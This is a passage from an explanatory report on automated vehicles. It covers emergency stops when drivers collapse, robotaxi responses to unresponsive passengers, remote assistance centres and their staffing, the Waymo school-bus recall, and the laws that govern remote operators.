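Regulators are still working out how to test this function. In November 2025, France proposed that manufacturers provide an objective way to determine when it starts, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025). Without one, testers cannot judge whether the warnings and hazard lights came on at the right moment. Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to make the function work well, because Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, lists "Unresponsive Driver Intervention" in its test protocol.

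### Emergency stops in Japanese buses

Even a vehicle that cannot drive itself can be built to stop when its driver collapses. In response to a series of crashes in which drivers had suddenly fallen ill, Japan's transport ministry (2016) published what it called the world's first guidelines for such emergency-stop systems. The guidelines cover every kind of motor vehicle except motorcycles. According to the ministry's later overview, incapacitated drivers cause 200 to 300 crashes a year.

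The stop can start in three ways: the driver presses a button, a passenger presses one, or the system detects the problem itself. A driver who presses the button is clearly requesting a stop. In the other two cases, the system first has to warn the driver and allow time to cancel, because a passenger may be playing a prank or a sensor may be wrong. The vehicle then slows at a rate that allows for standing passengers and following traffic, alerts the people on board, and sounds a warning to those outside.

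The simplest version brakes without steering. A more capable one stays in its lane as it slows, and the most advanced changes lanes if it can and pulls over. The ISO standard *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) calls the first two "straight stop" and "in-lane stop". A straight stop is better than nothing but may be inadequate on a bend or a two-way road. Most of the vehicles in the autopsy study drifted out of their path, and braking alone would only have shortened the drift.

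The ministry's 2018 guidelines added pulling over on motorways and automatically detecting a driver's collapse. Further guidelines in 2019 extended pulling over to ordinary roads, where the vehicle must also avoid stopping where it should not.

Coaches with stop buttons went on sale in July 2018. Busnews describes a model made by Hino with one switch near the driver's seat, within reach of a tour guide, and others above the front row of passenger seats. The buttons suit coaches because someone other than the driver is usually aboard to press them. In Hanna's survey, by contrast, 85% of the car drivers who crashed after a medical emergency were alone.

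Passengers have to know what the button is for. When the system reached city buses in 2019, a regional office of the ministry told its local branches to have operators explain it to passengers, especially those standing, who could fall when the bus brakes. The driver also has a switch. In *A Study on Operation Method for Emergency Stop Switch*, Tanaka, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) looked for a way to operate it that is easy for someone who has suddenly fallen ill.

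### In the lane, on the shoulder or on to a hospital

A car with a sick driver can go to one of three places, and each demands more of the automation than the one before.

| Where the car goes | What the car must be able to do | Main danger | How the patient gets care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops in its lane | Steer and brake | Traffic from behind | A crew comes to the car, in live traffic |
| Stops on the shoulder | Also find a gap and change lanes | The lane changes, then passing traffic | A crew comes to the car, with more room to work |
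| Drives to a hospital | Handle ordinary streets and junctions with nobody supervising | A crash, or getting worse with no treatment on the way | Hospital staff, at the end of the drive |

Stopping in the lane is quickest but can leave the car in fast traffic. A driver approaching from behind at 130 km/h who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes just as firmly needs about 217 metres to stop. That should be manageable on a straight road in daylight, but may not be if the car has stopped just past a bend at night. The shoulder is therefore usually the better place to stop, if there is one and the car can reach it safely.

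News coverage tends to feature cases in which the car drove on to a hospital. In 2016 a Tesla Model X driver in Missouri with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, covered about 20 miles on Autopilot. Motoring Research's *Self-driving Tesla Model X rushes owner to hospital* reports that Autopilot could not drive through towns and that he eventually took over. In April 2024 another owner had a mild heart attack and switched on Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which drove him 20 km to a hospital, according to OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Saves Driver During Heart Attack Emergency* (2024).

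The best-known case happened on 15 November 2025. A man driving a Model Y from Atlanta to Birmingham, Alabama, had severe chest pain and phoned his son. The son used his access to the car to change its destination to the nearest hospital and told the staff there to expect the car. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Navigates to Safety in a Medical Emergency* (2026) says doctors later confirmed that the new route had probably helped save the man's life. EVXL's *Tesla FSD v14 Drove a Man to the ER* (2026) reports that the man needed treatment on three arteries.

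In each of these cases the car was using driver assistance, which the driver must supervise, as Fortune (2026) notes of Full Self-Driving. A man with crushing chest pain can hardly do that, and his son could change the destination but not watch the traffic. If the software had missed a stopped lorry, there would have been no backup. The drives went well, but they don't show how often such drives would end in a crash, because the stories come from survivors and nobody seems to have counted the failures.

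Whether driving on helps the patient depends on the illness. Suppose an ambulance is ten minutes away and the hospital twenty. If the car stops, the crew arrives after ten minutes, spends ten at the roadside and gets the patient to the hospital after forty minutes in total. If the car drives on, the patient arrives after twenty, which could matter a great deal for a blocked artery. But the patient's heart might stop after five minutes, and a driver has no good way of predicting this. The crew would then reach a parked car five minutes later, while a patient in a moving car would wait another fifteen with nobody giving chest compressions.

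Tesla itself, under its account of the 2025 drive, advises pulling over, stopping the vehicle and calling 911. That is sound advice for any car whose system needs supervision.

A Cybertruck owner's emergency in early 2026 came closer to the right sequence. OECD's *Tesla's AI Self-Driving System Prevents Accident After Driver Passes Out* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, reports that he lost consciousness on a freeway and that the car slowed, switched on its hazard lights and pulled over. In the owner's own account, quoted by Teslarati, his wife called for help. She had been on the phone with him when he went silent and used a family location app to send responders, who found him within five minutes. A driver who had not been on the phone might have waited much longer.

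After responders attended to the driver, he refused to leave his truck on the freeway. He instead let it drive him to the emergency room, though he was poorly suited to supervise it because he had just passed out.

### When a passenger falls ill in a driverless car

A Level 4 robotaxi is designed to operate without a human driver, so it can take a sick passenger to a hospital, but the difficulty is finding out that the passenger is sick.

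A conscious rider can ask for help. Waymo tells riders that they can reach its support staff through the passenger screen or the app. It says the app also has a button for calling 911, which sends support an urgent notification. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has emergency call buttons above the passengers, on the screen and in the app, according to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*.

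If a rider is too ill to press a button, the car or its remote staff have to detect the problem. The first clear sign is probably often that nobody gets out when the trip ends. A remote worker speaks to the rider through the car's loudspeakers and looks at them through the interior cameras. If the rider doesn't respond, company rules often require a 911 call. The dispatcher judges how serious the case sounds and decides whom to send. The crew then has to find the car, keep it from moving and open a door.

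The chain worked well on 8 December 2025, when a woman in San Francisco went into the last stage of labour in a Waymo on her way to hospital and gave birth in the car. The company's support team detected "unusual activity", called her and alerted 911. Har (2025) reports in *A San Francisco woman just gave birth in a Waymo robotaxi* that the car arrived at the hospital before the emergency services could reach it. Waymo would not explain how it knew something was wrong. At least one earlier birth had taken place in a Waymo, in Phoenix.

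A birth is easier to detect than most emergencies because it involves a lot of noise and movement. A rider who has a stroke at the start of a forty-minute trip may appear to be asleep.

One Los Angeles rider fell asleep on a six-minute trip home from a party and woke when firefighters opened the door, nearly an hour after the trip had ended. A remote worker had tried repeatedly to wake him before calling 911. Transport Topics does not report when those attempts began. The call was a false alarm, but if his heart had stopped, help would have come far too late.

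Opening the car can cause further delay. Tom Dwiggins, the fire chief in Chandler, Arizona, wants all companies to use the same procedures for immobilising a vehicle, opening its doors and reaching its remote staff. His firefighters may have four minutes on the way to a call, and he says they cannot spend that time looking up which company's car it is.

### Austin's "sleepers"

Police and firefighters in Austin call a rider who will not wake up a "sleeper". The city recorded 99 sleeper calls in Waymo's first nine months of service there, according to Roger Patterson, a commander with the local ambulance service. About 3% of such calls ended with a trip to hospital.

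That makes roughly three patients, or about 33 emergency responses for each person taken to hospital. With only three patients in 99 calls, the long-run share of calls that end with someone taken to hospital could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 9%. Even at 9%, crews would make about 11 trips for each person taken to hospital.

Austin officials said at a public meeting that San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025. San Francisco officials did not give Bloomberg a figure despite repeated requests. Without the number of rides in each city, the two counts cannot show where riders are more likely to fall asleep, or whether either city handles the problem better.

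The calls take up a lot of staff because Austin's dispatchers treat a case as a possible heart attack if the remote worker does not know whether the rider is breathing. As an invented example, suppose each call occupies six people for half an hour. The 99 calls would then have used about 300 hours of staff time, or about 100 for each patient taken to hospital. That total is small for a city of Austin's size, but Patterson is concerned that the crews may be needed elsewhere at the time, and the number of calls will probably grow with the fleet.

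### False alarms and missed emergencies

A company can reduce false alarms by waiting longer or trying harder to wake the rider before it calls 911, but both delay help for the few who are ill. An extra signal can improve this trade-off if it distinguishes sleeping riders from sick ones.

Breathing is the obvious sign to monitor. Short-range radar can detect the small movements of a person's chest, and a good camera may too. Suppose 1,000 riders fail to respond and 30 of them need a hospital, the same share as in Austin. If the company calls 911 for every unresponsive rider, crews make 1,000 trips and miss none of the 30.

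If the company adds a sensor that correctly clears 90% of the sleepers and flags 90% of the sick, it calls 911 for 97 sleepers and 27 patients. Ambulances make 124 trips, fewer than five per patient, but three sick people get no ambulance. The accuracy figures are invented, but any real sensor will also miss some patients. A rider with a stroke or dangerously low blood sugar may breathe normally at first.

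It would be safer to use the sensor to decide what kind of help to send. If the car detects no breathing, the remote worker should call 911 immediately and report this. If the rider is breathing steadily, it may be enough to send a single crew without sirens, or a company roadside worker to shake the rider's shoulder while the remote worker keeps watching. The dispatcher in Austin would no longer have to assume a heart attack in every unclear case, so even the same number of calls would need fewer responders.

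The car can also try simpler checks, such as turning up the cabin lights, sounding an alarm, ringing the rider's phone or checking whether the rider has moved since the start of the trip. Slow or irregular breathing should count as a warning, since an opioid overdose can look like deep sleep. These checks involve closer monitoring of people in the cabin, and riders should know about it before they get in.

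Attempts to confirm that an unresponsive rider is breathing should also have a time limit. Two or three minutes is long enough, because a person in cardiac arrest can suffer brain damage within minutes.

### Who should respond, and who pays

David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, argues that its cars can be safer in an emergency than a taxi, because a taxi driver may not know how to respond. His argument has some merit, since a robotaxi has cabin cameras, precise location tracking and a line to staff who regularly deal with emergencies. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it has a specialised team to coordinate with first responders. The rider who woke up to firefighters says the experience made him more likely to use Waymo again.

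However, a taxi driver can reach back and shake a passenger, which would probably have resolved most of Austin's 99 cases in a few seconds. The robotaxi's advantage is clearest when a rider is awake and asks for help, or when there is obvious commotion, as in the San Francisco birth. With a silent rider, a competent taxi driver still seems the better backup, though nobody has published a comparison of outcomes.

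Cities object that they are paying for work a driver would have done. Patterson told Austin's council in April that the calls are "very resource-heavy", even though most of the riders need no further treatment. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, says companies have less reason to solve a problem when somebody else takes responsibility for it. He thinks local governments are heavily subsidising the development of automated driving.

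Texas law largely prevents cities from regulating automated vehicles, the Austin Chronicle reports, so Austin has to rely on persuasion, data and lobbying. Waymo did not attend the April meeting but said it had already been working with city and state officials.

A state that wanted to shift the cost to companies could charge them a fee based on fleet size, which would not affect a remote worker's decision to call for help. Charging for each unnecessary call would be a mistake, because it would reward the worker for hesitating when a rider might be dying. The state could also require companies to keep roadside staff close enough to check on riders who are breathing normally, which would replace part of what a taxi driver does.

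Setting such a rule sensibly would require data that only the companies have, and robotaxi operators publish no totals for sleeping riders or medical emergencies. The global rules adopted in June 2026 will require manufacturers to monitor and report how their automated vehicles perform on the road (UN News, 2026), but an unconscious passenger may not count as driving performance. Useful figures would include how many riders per 100,000 trips failed to respond, how long the company took to call 911 and how many of those riders went to hospital. The companies should also report riders who turned out to be ill when nobody had called for help, since a city's emergency records may not show that the car's systems failed to detect the illness.

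## Helping a driverless vehicle from a remote centre

When a driverless car meets a problem its software cannot solve, it usually sends a request to a person at a screen. Companies said little about these workers until February 2026, when Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent questions to seven companies. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, answered in writing, as did Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, Nuro, Motional and May Mobility. They explained how the help works, but none gave the number of requests.

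### One request, there and back

Suppose a Waymo car comes to roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern, an example from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024). The request goes through these steps:

1. The software judges the scene ambiguous. According to Waymo's letter, it may ask for help even when it could confidently go on.
2. It sends a specific question, such as which lane the cones close, to a free worker who has passed a test for that type of request.
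3. The worker looks at live pictures from the outside cameras and a 3D drawing of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video.
4. The worker answers the question, tells the car to use a particular lane or proposes a path.
5. The software compares the advice with the scene as it is by then, and accepts or rejects it.
6. The car drives on or stays where it is. If nothing works, a roadside crew fetches it.

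The exchange between the car and the remote worker takes seconds on average, and the car usually resolves the question before the worker replies. In one of Waymo's videos, a car waited before following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

The worker then returns to a pool and takes the next request from any car. Nobody at Waymo watches a particular car between requests. Zoox's staff do monitor the fleet, but they too give guidance only when a car requests it.

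### Advice, a path or the controls

A remote worker may give the car a fact about the scene, propose a path through it, or steer and brake the car directly. A fact such as "the left lane is closed" is something the car should have worked out from its own sensors. The software still plans the manoeuvre, but relies on what the worker has told it. A worker who proposes a path also does part of the planning, and the software can check that path for obstacles before following it. In remote driving, the worker watches the road, chooses the path, and steers and brakes continuously over a video link, so a frozen picture or a late command can cause a crash.

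Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, argue that robotaxi companies choose remote advice over remote driving largely because it is easier to build. They consider a driverless truck travelling between two depots. A remote driver could take over before a crash scene and steer through it, or drive the truck along several miles of road without lane markings. An adviser can normally help only once the truck has stopped, which may itself block traffic, and the truck must then manage the rest of the road alone. However, remote driving needs good network coverage all the way, and gaps would divide the area where it works into separate parts. The analysis involved no test drives, and Hans works for Vay, which sells remote driving, but it is hard to dispute that remote driving suits long stretches of unmarked road better.

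Tesla uses both methods. Its workers can advise a car, change its path or nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards. As a last resort they can drive it at up to 10 mph, taking control only when it is moving at 2 mph or less. Tesla says this lets workers move a badly placed car out of the way without waiting for a field crew.

Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that comes close to it. A specially trained worker can use the tool to move a stopped car from a fast lane onto the shoulder at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. By February nobody had used it outside training.

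The table combines the letters with later answers to the senator's staff, which appear in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between the vehicle and the worker.

| Company | Where the workers are | What they can do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Answer questions, choose lanes, propose paths | Median 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
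| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Advise, change the path, nudge the car, drive it at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Zoox | Several US centres | Assess the scene, suggest a path | 333 ms at worst |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | Approve the vehicle's proposals or suggest others | 100 to 140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Nuro | United States | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Motional | Las Vegas | Approve a plan, suggest another, order a stop | 300 ms to the worker, 80 ms back |
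| Aurora (trucks) | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | Give information and advice | Not given |

These answers date from February and March 2026. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 workers were then on duty at any moment for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The fleet has since grown to roughly 4,000. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) puts the company's rides in California alone at about 357,000 a week in September, close to the 400,000 that Waymo reported for the whole country in February. No newer staffing figure is public, but if 70 workers were still on duty, each would cover about 57 cars.

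### Delay, workload and the view from the desk

There is experimental evidence that short delays impair remote driving. Markey's office cites a 2019 simulator experiment in which Neumeier and colleagues had 28 people drive with various delays. The participants' driving got worse when the delay reached about 300 milliseconds. A car covers 8.7 metres in that time at 65 mph but only 1.3 metres at 10 mph, so Tesla's speed limit removes much of the danger.

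No research has identified the delay at which remote advice becomes dangerous, as Markey's office acknowledges. It is probably much longer. If the delay is the same in both directions, a signal to the Philippines and back takes half a second, while the worker may need several seconds to look at the scene and choose an answer. During a five-second exchange, a car moving at 25 mph travels 56 metres. Cutting a tenth of a second from the network delay would hardly change that distance. The car has to check whether the scene has changed since it sent the request, or wait somewhere safe until the answer arrives.

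A worse handicap is that the remote worker joins partway through the event. A supervising driver has been on the road for the previous minute and may have seen the patrol car pull across. The remote worker sees a few camera views of a street they may not know and can't feel the car move. They can rewind the video to see some of what they missed, but that takes time. Waymo measures its workers by how correct their answers are and how long they take, so a worker who wants to do well on time has a reason not to rewind.

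Workload can also be too low. Attention declines during long gaps between requests, while a rush leaves workers no time to look properly. Companies deal with this very differently. Aurora's workers do 12-hour shifts. May Mobility's work shifts of under eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Tesla limits its workers to five days in a row, typically with 7.5 hours of active work a day. Truck advisers may have a quieter job than robotaxi advisers, but such different limits suggest that at least some companies chose theirs without much evidence.

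Experiments on displays would be cheap to run because Waymo already trains its workers on recordings of real events. It could show the same recordings to some workers with the rewind function and to others without it, then publish each group's error rates and answer times.

### Robotaxis that passed school buses

Between May and 11 November 2025, Waymo cars in Atlanta drove past school buses with extended stop arms six times, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the trip that led to a federal investigation. On 22 September, a car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students getting off, and continued along the bus's left side.

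Austin's school district documented 19 cases that autumn of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. In one, the car passed while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025).

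Waymo declined to pause service because it believed its latest software had made the cars safe enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A pause would have cost the company its rush-hour business, but it would have protected the children immediately, even if the engineers had misunderstood the fault.

According to Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, the cars had long had a feature that kept them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how they predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way, and would then drive on to clear the road. Waymo corrected this in all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

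Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025) reports that by 1 December Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year in Austin, and the school district had published its videos. Four days later the company announced a recall, which it filed on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles that already had the new software.

The fault described in the filing cannot account for every case. The release reached most cars in mid-September, about four months after the first incident in Atlanta, and Waymo linked only 12 citations to it. The two Austin incidents in January happened after the repair. On 12 January the remote worker wrongly answered "No", and on 14 January a Waymo passed a bus on a special-needs route.

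On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to assess whether Waymo's school bus recall had worked. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026), the agency found that most of the reported incidents happened after the remedy date. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, the number Waymo had reported updating, according to dpa-AFX's *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026).

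Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is fairly good evidence of progress, because in the autumn of 2025 its cars were committing about 1.5 violations a week in Austin alone. At that rate, they would have committed about 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks between April and early November.

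The comparison assumes that Waymo drove as much around school buses as before and that the district kept looking for violations. A violation leads to a citation only if a camera or an officer catches it. The date Waymo chose suggests that citations continued for months after a repair the company had called sufficient.

According to Education Week (2026), the company also says that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week and that it believes they handle them better than human drivers do. Human drivers did badly in Austin on 12 January, when five of them passed the same bus. However, a district can discourage individual drivers with fines, while a fault in shared software affects every car until the company fixes it.

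### Why the car accepted the "No"

According to the NTSB, three cars had already passed the bus on 12 January when the Waymo sent its question, and a fourth passed before the remote worker answered.

Five weeks later Waymo assured Markey that its software can reject a worker's suggestions, and the other companies gave similar assurances. Markey's office says the Austin case casts doubt on these assurances. The office also raises the possibility that a slow connection or a worker without a US licence was to blame, but both explanations are unlikely. The bus's stop arms were out from when the car requested help until it left, so a slightly delayed picture would also have shown them out, and the worker was in Michigan, not the Philippines.

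The NTSB has not explained why the car accepted the answer. The most likely reason is that Waymo's check was meant to catch a different kind of error. Waymo says its software rejects path suggestions that are unsafe in current conditions, and the software can test a path against the objects its sensors detect. But this worker answered a factual question, and the software was already unsure of the answer. Once it had accepted that there was no school bus with active signals, the law no longer seemed to require a stop, and if the lane ahead was clear, the software had no other reason to stay stopped.

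A second check would therefore need evidence that does not come from the first answer, such as what the car's own cameras have detected. If they have detected flashing red lights or an extended stop arm with reasonable confidence, the car should stay where it is even if the first worker answers "No", and send the question to a second worker.

The rule can treat the two answers differently, because a wrong "Yes" only holds up an empty robotaxi until the bus leaves, while a wrong "No" may send it towards a child. One "Yes" should be enough to keep the car waiting, but it should set off only if two workers each answer "No" without seeing the other's answer.

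Suppose one worker gives a wrong "No" to one such question in 1,000. If two workers made mistakes independently, both would be wrong once in a million. But if a tenth of the mistakes come from a picture that would mislead anybody, the second worker repeats those, and the rate falls only to about one in 10,000. The second worker should therefore get different material, such as another camera angle or the ten seconds of video before the car stopped. For example, a still picture may catch flashing lights between flashes.

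The question should also be split in two. A worker could answer "No" to "Is this a school bus with active signals?" either because they thought the bus had switched off its lights or because they took it for a city bus. If the car asked about the vehicle type separately, it could compare the reply with its own classification and catch the second mistake immediately.

Finally, the car should treat a remote worker's answer as valid only for a limited time. It should keep checking for a school bus's stop arm as it pulls away and brake if it detects one. These precautions take extra staff time, but only for the small share of questions where a wrong answer could kill someone.

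### How many workers a fleet needs

If each of 2,000 active cars in a fleet sends one request an hour, and each request occupies a worker for 60 seconds, the requests create 2,000 minutes of work every hour. That is enough to keep about 33 workers busy all the time.

A centre with only that many would have long queues, because requests do not arrive evenly. Erlang C, a standard formula for call centres, assumes that calls arrive at random and vary in length. It gives an average wait of more than a minute with 34 workers and less than two seconds with 40. With 70, a car would almost never wait.

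If each car sends three requests an hour, the work would keep 100 people busy. Seventy people can answer 4,200 of the 6,000 requests that arrive each hour, so the backlog grows by 1,800 an hour. After ten minutes, 300 requests are waiting and a new one waits more than four minutes. After an hour, the wait is about 26 minutes.

That assumes cars go on sending requests while they wait. If each car stops until it gets an answer, the queue eventually levels off, but with about 600 of the 2,000 cars standing still. The 70 workers have plenty of time at one request per car per hour and can keep up with two, but not with three.

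### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sent a worker a request to confirm this before the car crossed. Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, the requests spiked, some answers were late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. The company suspended its service.

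None of these requests was difficult, but hundreds of cars sent the same one at the same time, and an hourly average does not show such a surge. In the invented fleet, a surge like this would occur if each car met ten dark traffic signals an hour and requested help with three of them. Delay also creates more work, because a car waiting at a junction obstructs the cars behind it, which may then send requests of their own.

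Extra staff would help only if they were already nearby and trained. Reducing the number of requests is faster. One worker could confirm a power cut for a whole district, and the software could apply that answer at every dark signal there. Waymo said it would give its cars information about outages so they could cross junctions with fewer confirmations. This should prevent the queue of requests, but it removes a human check at junctions where other drivers may be confused. The company therefore needs to know how often that check had caught a mistake.

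A company can also put fewer vehicles in service. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote workers are and, when necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more staff or moves requests to another centre. This is sensible provided it starts before requests begin to queue, because withdrawing cars that are already stuck also takes remote work.

DiFeliciantonio (2026) reports in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* that traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctions during power cuts brought public scrutiny of self-driving cars in the city.

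### Who has a legal duty

Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires every driverless vehicle to have a named "technical supervisor" who can switch it off and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. Hans and Walter explain that, under the accompanying ordinance, the supervisor is responsible for compliance with traffic law but does not have to watch the vehicle all the time. The vehicle must check any manoeuvre that the supervisor orders, and bring itself to a minimal risk condition if the manoeuvre would endanger people. The Austin car might well have passed that check, since the NTSB's account mentions nobody in its path.

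In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a vehicle without a user-in-charge to have a licensed operator, a company with general responsibility for detecting and dealing with problems during the journey.

Since April 2023, Japan's Road Traffic Act has required a driverless service to have a supervisor, who may be on board or at a remote centre. The supervisor needs no driving licence because the job does not involve driving. After a crash, someone must notify the emergency services and go to the scene.

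The British approach is the best fit for a case like the wrong "No", because the worker gave the answer but the company wrote the question, designed the screen and decided how many cars each person would serve. A duty on the individual worker is still useful against plain carelessness.

Zoox says it follows California's older rules on training remote staff. Nuro says the state's DMV reviews its California-based remote assistants and lists them on the company's permits. The DMV's new regulations in 2026 did not satisfy Dave Cortese, who chairs the state senate's transportation committee. In his office's *Senator Dave Cortese Responds to California DMV Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, he argued that they showed why California needed his bill, SB 1246.

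The bill became law on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). The version sent to the governor requires remote drivers to be in the United States and hold a US driving licence, according to the Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. It also requires companies to tell local authorities the location and condition of their vehicles in a system-wide failure such as the one during the blackout.

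The first draft was much stricter. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, that draft would also have required remote assistants to be in the country and hold a California licence. It called for at least one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles, which lawmakers later relaxed to one for every five. For a fleet of 3,000, those ratios would require 1,000 and 600 workers, compared with Waymo's 70. The drafts differed so much that operators should check the final text for any ratio.

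Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* rightly objects that a fixed ratio of workers to cars doesn't account for how often the cars need help. At one worker for every five cars, the hypothetical fleet of 2,000 would need 400 workers, but only about 33 of them would be busy on an ordinary day. The rest would have little to do, which would make it hard for them to stay alert.

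A limit on waiting times would be better. A company would have to answer, say, 99% of requests within 30 seconds, including during a simulated blackout, or take cars off the road until it could. A company whose cars rarely needed help could employ fewer people, so companies would have a reason to improve their software.

No federal standard governs remote assistance. Senator Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). In July 2026, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. Supporters say it would set nationwide standards to keep automated vehicles from impeding emergency operations, as ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) reports. The bill focuses on emergency scenes, so the everyday advice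 that remote staff give robotaxis may remain largely unregulated even if it passes.

### Workers in the Philippines

At a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, Waymo confirmed that some of its remote workers are in the Philippines. In a letter to Markey two weeks later, it said about half are there. Of the seven companies, only Waymo has remote staff abroad. Buddy Carter, a Republican, wrote to the Transportation Department urging it to investigate (Office of Representative Buddy Carter, 2026). Markey, a Democrat, is concerned about slower connections, unfamiliarity with US roads and weaker legal protection for data. He also objects to automating driving jobs while relying on lower-paid workers abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino 'response agents' for help* (2026).

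Waymo answers that network quality matters more than distance, and that its two US sites have the same delay despite being over 1,000 miles apart. The overseas workers must hold a Philippine driving licence, have a clean driving record and speak English well, and Waymo trains them in local US road rules. Workers in the United States handle collisions and other complex events. Having several sites also makes it easier to staff the service at all hours and allows one site to take over if another fails.

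The delay argument is weak when remote staff only give advice, because an extra tenth of a second each way makes little difference. The argument about road rules is stronger, because many countries do not require drivers to stop for a school bus on the far side of the road, and a worker who learned to drive in one of them may not expect the rule. But a licence test covers this briefly, if at all. If the Michigan worker who gave the wrong answer had a US licence, it did not prevent the mistake. A test on recorded school-bus scenes would show more about a worker's competence than the country that issued the licence. One wrong answer from a US centre does not prove that the overseas staff are as good, but Waymo could settle that by publishing error rates for each site.

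In a letter quoted in MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026), Markey also warned that hostile actors could physically take over a foreign centre, which might give them "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". Waymo's workers cannot steer the cars, so this overstates what they can do. But intruders could send false answers, which can set a car moving, as the Austin case shows. A second worker at a different site would help against both this and ordinary mistakes.

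California's new law may do little to change where remote staff work, because its location rule applies to remote drivers and Waymo's overseas workers only give advice. Tesla does use remote driving, but its workers are already in Texas and California.

### Keeping the request rate secret

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles need remote help. His office argues that the public cannot judge how autonomous the cars are without this figure. It is particularly concerned about Tesla, whose remote staff can drive its cars.

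The companies call the rate of requests for remote help a trade secret, but two of their other arguments against disclosing it have some merit. Waymo says a raw count would mislead because its cars send many requests that they then resolve on their own. May Mobility notes that companies define and measure requests differently, so their figures would not be comparable.

Waymo also kept the size of its remote staff confidential until February. Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* calls the disclosure an important clue to how often the cars need help, but the staff size gives only a loose upper limit on that rate. Waymo's cars were driving about four million miles a week, or some 24,000 miles an hour on average. If all 70 workers answered one-minute requests without a pause, they could handle 4,200 an hour, or one for every 5.7 miles. If requests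 averaged ten seconds, the limit would be about one per mile. The true rate could be far lower than either limit.

Motional was more open about the kind of help its vehicles need. About 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% by March 2026. This drop shows that its software got better at getting around obstacles, unless other kinds of request became more common. Competitors would learn nothing obviously useful from these figures.

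Secrecy about mistakes is harder to defend than secrecy about the rate. Markey had asked about every crash, disengagement or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Waymo declined on 17 February, citing confidentiality. Two weeks later, the NTSB published its account of the wrong answer in Austin. Zoox referred Markey to its federal crash reports, but those would not normally include a car passing a school bus without hitting anyone.

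Regulators could require every company to report three figures, defined the same way: the number of answered requests per 1,000 miles that changed what the vehicle did, the longest waits in each city, and the number of wrong answers that led the vehicle to break a traffic law or endanger someone. A regulator can receive the first figure in confidence if it is commercially sensitive, but the other two should be public.

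## Dealing with crashes and emergency scenes

In the first seconds after a crash, nobody at a remote centre has time to look at the images and decide what the car should do, so its software must either keep the car where it is or move it out of the way. A car that has hit something should normally stay still, because somebody may be underneath it. The same decision arises at other people's emergencies, but there the car often should move, for example when it is in front of an ambulance.

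### After the vehicle's own crash

A human driver who feels a bump can stop, get out and look. With a driverless car, the software, the remote staff and the people at the scene have to share that job. A sensible order of action is:

1. Detect the impact, however light, and record which part of the car it affected.
2. Stop and stay still with the hazard lights on, even in a traffic lane.
3. Find out whether anyone is under the car or touching it. The remote worker should replay the seconds before the impact and account for everyone who was nearby, since a person who has disappeared from view may be underneath.
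4. Call the emergency services. If step 3 takes more than a few seconds, the call should come first, with a warning that someone may be trapped.
5. Speak to the occupants, ask whether they are hurt and tell them whether to get out.
6. Secure the vehicle so that it cannot drive off while a crew is working on it. The crew may also have to disconnect the battery.
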